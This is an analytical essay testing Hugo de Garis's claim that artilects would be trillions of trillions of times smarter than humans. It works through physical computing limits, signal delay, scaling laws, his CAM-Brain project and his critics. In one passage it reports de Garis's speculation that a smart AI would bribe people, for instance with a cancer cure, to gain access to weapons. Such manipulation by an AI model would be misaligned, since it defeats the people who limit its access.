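A reversible machine could instead run slowly. Suppose, as a rough guess, that a circuit loses the whole electronvolt when a flip takes a femtosecond, and proportionally less when the flip is slower. A handheld machine on 100 watts could then flip each atom about 800,000 times a second, or 8 x 10^29 flips a second across all its atoms. That is far below 10^40, but about 10^14 times de Garis's figure for the brain.

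An asteroid would have to run much more slowly. Heat leaves through the surface, and doubling an object's width gives it eight times as many atoms but only four times the surface. At room temperature, an asteroid 200 kilometres wide can radiate about 6 x 10^13 watts. Even if coolant could carry all the heat to the surface, each of the asteroid's 4 x 10^44 atoms could flip only about 30 times a second, which is no faster than many neurons fire.

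| Machine | Flips per second | Ratio to the brain's 10^16 |
|---|---|---|
| Handheld, de Garis's figure | 10^40 | 10^24 |
| Handheld on 100 watts, erasing a bit at every flip | 3.5 x 10^22 | 3.5 x 10^6 |
| Handheld on 100 watts, reversible and slow | 8 x 10^29 | 8 x 10^13 |
| Asteroid, de Garis's 2008 figure | 10^52 | 10^36 |
| Asteroid 200 km wide, erasing a bit at every flip | 2 x 10^34 | 2 x 10^18 |
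| Asteroid 200 km wide, reversible and slow | 10^46 | 10^30 |

The slow reversible figures are probably optimistic. As Frank points out, a real device constantly leaks some energy, so slowing it down stops helping beyond a certain point. The asteroid is still far ahead of the brain in every row, but it can't combine its full size with full speed.

### Signals across an asteroid

The million-fold speed advantage that de Garis gave artilects, based on how fast their signals travel, is reasonable for a machine the size of a brain. But an asteroid 200 kilometres wide is more than a million times wider than a brain. Light takes about 0.7 milliseconds to cross it, and a fast nerve signal takes about as long to cross 15 centimetres of brain. For any thought that involves the whole machine, the extra distance cancels the extra speed. (Many nerve fibres in the brain carry signals much more slowly,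 so the asteroid might keep a modest lead.)

De Garis's claim about the doctorate is a good test. Signal delay does not rule out his first figure of 30 seconds, because a fast mind can be small. At one bit per atom, the 10^22 bits he allowed for a simulated brain would fit into a cube about 5 millimetres wide, which light crosses in less than 20 picoseconds.

He then wrote that an asteroid could spread the work over all its "brain equivalents" and finish in "picoseconds or less". This cannot be right, because light travels only 0.3 millimetres in a picosecond, so no part of the asteroid could use a result from further away. A ball of rock with that radius has about 10^19 atoms, a thousandth of the number de Garis allowed for a single brain. A doctorate is also hard to divide up, because a student usually has to see how one idea turned out before choosing the next. An asteroid might complete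 a vast number of doctorates in parallel, but each would still take about 30 seconds, and only if its circuits could run that fast without overheating.

Sandberg dealt with these trade-offs in a 1999 paper about "Jupiter brains", computers the size of planets. Packing the parts closely shortens the delays but makes heat harder to remove. Light takes nearly half a second to cross a body as wide as Jupiter, so distant regions of such a machine would have to do most of their work independently. De Garis thought gravity might be the problem at this size and did not discuss delay.

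His totals still break no known law of physics. Lloyd applied the Margolus-Levitin bound to all the energy in a kilogram of matter, including the energy of its mass, and got about 5 x 10^50 operations a second. By that standard, an apple could make about ten billion times more flips than de Garis claimed. To reach the limit, though, the computer would have to turn all its matter into energy, and Lloyd compared its memory to a thermonuclear explosion at a billion degrees. In a machine that stays solid, each atom has about one electronvolt to compute with and can flip no faster than de Garis's one flip per femtosecond.

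## How to judge the step from capacity to godlike intelligence

If engineers built a machine that flipped bits 10^24 times as fast as a brain, they would still have to make it think. De Garis accepted this, but his ratio compares only bit-flipping speeds, and most of the conclusions he drew from it are about minds.

In the 2001 draft, de Garis wrote that an artilect trying to communicate with a person would be like a person trying to communicate with a rock. He also compared people to mosquitoes, which we swat without thinking about how intricate they are. He expected anyone who kept adding artilect parts to their brain to become "virtually indistinguishable" from a pure machine. That same year, he wrote on Kurzweil's website that the first true artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings.

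De Garis makes separate claims about how fast an artilect would think, how well it would think, what it could do to people and how much it would matter morally. Capacity alone doesn't establish any of them.

### What the conclusions need besides capacity

De Garis's rock comparison is about speed. He wrote that rocks change shape over millions of years and that people don't live long enough to wait for a message. He estimated that an artilect would think a million times faster than a person, so a sentence that takes three seconds to say would seem to it to last about five weeks, which is roughly the pace at which people once exchanged letters by sailing ship. A rock that took a million years to say the same sentence would be about 10^13 times slower than a person, so the comparison exaggerates de Garis's estimate by a factor of ten million.

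His claim about speed is still the easiest to defend. Skeptic magazine quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as arguing in 2008 that a brain could physically run a million times faster than ours without reversible or quantum computing. Such a brain would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. But someone would first have to supply a mind worth speeding up. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would reach any human insight.

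De Garis made a similar point about mice. A mouse could never study general relativity, he wrote, because it lacks the neural circuitry. He is surely right, but Einstein's brain differs from a mouse's partly in its kind of circuitry, and the capacity ratio measures only the amount of activity. De Garis had distinguished between the two in his 1989 essay, where he suggested that artilects might surpass us in quality as well as quantity by discovering new principles of intelligence. Nobody can tell from a count of bit flips whether such principles exist.

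A machine's power depends on what it has access to. When a reader asked why people couldn't just keep artilects away from weapons, de Garis replied that a smart one would bribe people for access, perhaps by offering a cure for cancer. This is plausible, and an artilect wouldn't need 10^24 times the brain's capacity to do it. But it would have to find the cure first, and tumours would still grow at their usual rate. Even if the artilect thought a million times faster than we do, a one-year drug trial would still take a year.

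De Garis argued that enhanced humans would be mostly machine because an asteroid's 10^40 components would far outnumber a brain's 10^10 neurons, although he allowed that the two might contribute about equally at first. But a human body contains roughly 40 trillion bacteria, several hundred for every neuron, and we don't consider a person mostly bacterial. An implant would make someone mostly machine only if it did most of the thinking or controlled the person's actions, and a memory chip does neither.

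Moral worth is the hardest of the four to derive from a ratio of capacities. If worth followed capacity, the supercomputers that nearly matched the brain's bit rate in 2008 would each have been worth nearly one person, yet de Garis called them far from intelligent. He also wrote that he was not the type to calmly sacrifice a billion lives for one advanced artilect, although a machine worth 10^24 people would outweigh those lives by a factor of a million billion.

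A better argument would be based on the number of minds. If an asteroid ran 10^18 simulated people, each able to be happy or suffer, many moral philosophers would agree that it mattered enormously. That argument needs an account of which machines have experiences, and de Garis didn't offer one. He tried to persuade the ethicist Peter Singer to write a book on such questions. Singer answered by email that he couldn't decide between "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time".

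### How de Garis answered the objection

Colleagues told de Garis that he was treating capacity as if it were intelligence, and his wording sometimes gives them reason to think so. At the start of his 2008 paper, he promised to prove that artilects will have mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above ours. But his calculation makes this depend on neuroscience. He had conceded this plainly in 2001, when he called speed and size "prerequisites" that do not automatically add up to intelligence.

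De Garis expected machine intelligence to follow because brains show that matter can be intelligent and conscious. The food a pregnant woman eats becomes a baby that is both, so he reasoned that scientists who copied nature closely enough would eventually succeed. This was his reply to the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that a mind needs more than computation. The reply is good because an engineer who copies the brain also copies whatever else it uses. But if Penrose is right, the copy's intelligence would come from something other than bit flips, and the capacity ratio would be irrelevant.

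The existence of human brains also shows only that human-level intelligence is possible. Yudkowsky asked why AI should cross the gap from amoeba to human and then stop at human genius, and it is hard to think of a reason. But concluding that AI will go somewhat beyond genius is very different from concluding that it will go 10^24 times beyond.

De Garis expected molecule-sized robots to reveal how the brain works. *Hugo de Garis*, a profile by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, reports that around 2001 he said scanning a brain was probably a decade or two away. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The researchers used electron microscope images of thin slices rather than tiny robots. A human brain has more than 600,000 times as many neurons, so his forecast was too early, though the general direction was right.

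### Did evolved circuits deliver?

De Garis thought engineers could build circuits without understanding every one of them. A genetic algorithm, the copy-and-mutate method he used, scores only what a circuit does, so the circuit can be too complicated for any designer to follow. He called this "complexity independence" and considered it the method's great strength.

De Garis staked his career on the idea. In 1993 he began announcing his goal of an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001, and people laughed at him. In an early abstract, he gave the goal as "a billion neurons and upwards". By early 2001 there were four CAM-Brain Machines. According to de Garis, each had the processing power of 10,000 PCs, cost $500,000 and could handle 75 million neurons. He said this was only about a factor of ten short of his target.

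The machine had room for 75 million neurons, but de Garis's team was still evolving single modules of about a thousand, such as one that detected whether a line was moving up or down. Some modules didn't evolve at all, and he called the work "a black art" because no theory explained how to improve it. He admitted that he still had no artificial brain to show people and that journalists were getting impatient. Berkeley Lab's *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* describes his plan for a robot kitten controlled by radio from a brain of up to 32,000 modules. He had said that presenting the machine would turn the project from science fiction into science fact.

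Some of this was bad luck. *The exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (Broderick, 2002) reposted de Garis's account of how the project ended. At Starlab, the Brussels laboratory he joined after leaving Japan, switching on the machine often cut the building's power. Starlab didn't fully pay the engineer who had built the machine, so the engineer turned it off over the internet. Then Starlab went bankrupt. De Garis saw his machine run for about a month.

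A month is too short to show that evolution can't build a brain. By the summer of 2002, de Garis's group had dropped evolution anyway, in favour of quantum algorithms that were supposed to test every possible network at once. That idea conflicts with the limits on quantum search. In 2008 he announced a four-year project in China to build a brain from 15,000 evolved modules, but he retired in 2010.

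Goertzel admired the machine but noticed a problem that better funding wouldn't have solved. To evolve a circuit, an engineer has to specify exactly which outputs it should give for which inputs. This is easy for a moving line but much harder for something like learning to get along with other minds, where there is no exact right output. More capacity lets an engineer test more circuits, but the engineer still has to know what the circuits should do.

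The networks that de Garis evolved for his doctorate show how little raw capacity can do without a good test. Each had 16 neurons and 256 connections, with 8 bits to set the strength of each connection, so there were 2,048 bits and about 10^616 ways to set them. A machine 10^24 times faster could try every combination of about 80 more bits, enough for ten more of the 256 connections. Evolution got stick legs to walk after far fewer trials because he could use the networks that walked slightly better than the others to guide the search.

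### Extending the IQ trend

De Garis hoped that neuroscientists would eventually explain why Einstein's brain was better than most people's. They could plot IQ against some feature of the brain, such as the number of connections per neuron, and then "just extend the trend". He thought this might develop into a full "intelligence theory".

IQ is a poor measure of how many times more intelligent a machine is than a person. Psychologists set the average score at 100 and space the scores so that about two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. A score shows where someone ranks among other people. The scale has no true zero, so a person with an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as an average person, and no score represents a trillion times average intelligence. Even a score of 200 would correspond to about one person in 76 billion, which is many more people than are alive.

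The trend may also be weak. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) pooled brain scans and test results from more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, so volume accounts for only about 6% of the variation in IQ. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. Where neurons are and how they connect matters a great deal.

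In 2008 de Garis described human intelligence as one "data point" among many possible kinds. A theory covering all of them would be far more useful than an extended line on a graph, but he didn't say what it would contain.

### What 10^24 times more computing buys

Even with a good design, extra capacity may add less than its size suggests. In a game like chess, with about 35 legal moves per turn, a program that examines every possible move has to look at 35 positions to see one move ahead, 1,225 to see two and about 43,000 to see three. Each further move takes 35 times more computing. Since 35^15 is about 10^23 and 35^16 is about 5 x 10^24, a program with 10^24 times more computing could look about 15 moves further ahead, or seven or eight for each player. Going from de Garis's handheld machine to his asteroid, another factor of 10^12, would add fewer than eight more moves.

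Good chess programs skip lines of play that can't affect their choice, which at best doubles the extra depth to about 31 moves. Better judgement helps more. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess and beat the leading program Stockfish while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. (It had used a great deal of computing to learn.)

Whether returns diminish depends on what one measures. A chess player with 10^24 times more computing might see only fifteen moves further than an otherwise equal opponent, but would hardly ever lose. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, the squares can be filled in at most 362,880 orders. A child can learn never to lose, and no amount of computing improves on that. De Garis would need to show that most of the problems an artilect cares about are like chess.

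Language models provide a measured example. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) found that a model's "loss", which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, was inversely proportional to computing power raised to the power of 0.05, so doubling the computing power cut the loss by about 3%. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor and colleagues, 2025) found almost the same exponent, 0.049, for models trained on images as well as text. If the trend continued, 10^24 times more computing power would divide the loss by about 16.

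The fall in loss can't continue unchanged, because text is partly unpredictable. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted a formula for loss with a minimum of 1.69. The formula gives their own model, Chinchilla, a loss of about 1.94, so even infinite computing would lower it by only 13%. They also found that training data should grow along with the model. Using 10^24 times Chinchilla's computing in this way would take about a trillion times its 1.4 trillion word-pieces of training text, which is more than people have written.

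But loss doesn't measure intelligence directly, and the last few percent of improvement in it could matter a lot, because a model might have to understand a proof or a diagnosis better than its author did to predict it as well as possible. We can't calculate how intelligent an artilect would be from these formulas, but they don't support the idea that 10^24 times the computing means 10^24 times the intelligence.

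### Critics and replies

Few critics have addressed de Garis by name. Besides Singer and Goertzel, the religion scholar Robert Geraci discusses him in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), where he treats the artilect war as a religious story about the end of the world. De Garis himself called his outlook a "scientific religion". Geraci helps explain the idea's appeal, but its resemblance to a religious idea doesn't make it false.

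Another objection is that faster chips won't produce intelligence by themselves. The virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier made this argument in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), complaining that software was getting slower and more bloated as hardware improved. The computer scientist Rich Sutton took nearly the opposite view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), arguing that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that exploit more computing had repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise.

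Sutton's essay supports de Garis's emphasis on capacity and his use of evolution, which is a general method of this kind, but gives less support to his plan to work out the brain's principles and build them in. Lanier's complaint has held up poorly for AI. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that better methods had halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. But the effect of better methods also makes hardware alone a poor guide to what a machine can do.

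Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence is not a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, and a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, but neither is smarter than us overall. If Kelly is right, "trillions of trillions of times smarter" has no clear meaning. The philosopher David Chalmers had already suggested a way around this problem in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His argument requires only that machines have some ability they can use to build successors with more of it, and that improving this ability tends to improve other useful abilities too. This supports the idea of machines far beyond us without assuming a single scale, but it doesn't support de Garis's number.

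In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that returns diminish as good ideas get harder to find. Keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He also argues that exponential growth in hardware has often produced only linear gains in performance. Chalmers thought that small differences in ability could have large effects, such as the difference between what Alan Turing and an average person could design. Thorstad considers such examples too weak as evidence for an explosion of intelligence. He mainly criticizes the idea of machines that keep improving themselves, which de Garis proposed in 1989 but didn't need for his later ratio. Thorstad's argument about hardware applies directly to that ratio.

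### Evidence from 2026

AI has settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (December 2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. De Garis was right that machines could overtake people at very demanding intellectual work, and that engineers could get there without understanding every circuit. But the engineers didn't need the atomic-scale capacity he called a prerequisite. They used chips whose memory takes millions of atoms per bit, and they trained their networks largely on human writing instead of copying the brain.

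The same generation of models struggles with more ordinary research. In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to stick with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. This fits de Garis's concession that capacity isn't enough. It also raises a problem for his habit of expressing intelligence as a multiple of the human level, because AI can now settle problems that mathematicians couldn't for decades, yet leading models still have trouble telling which of their own results matter.
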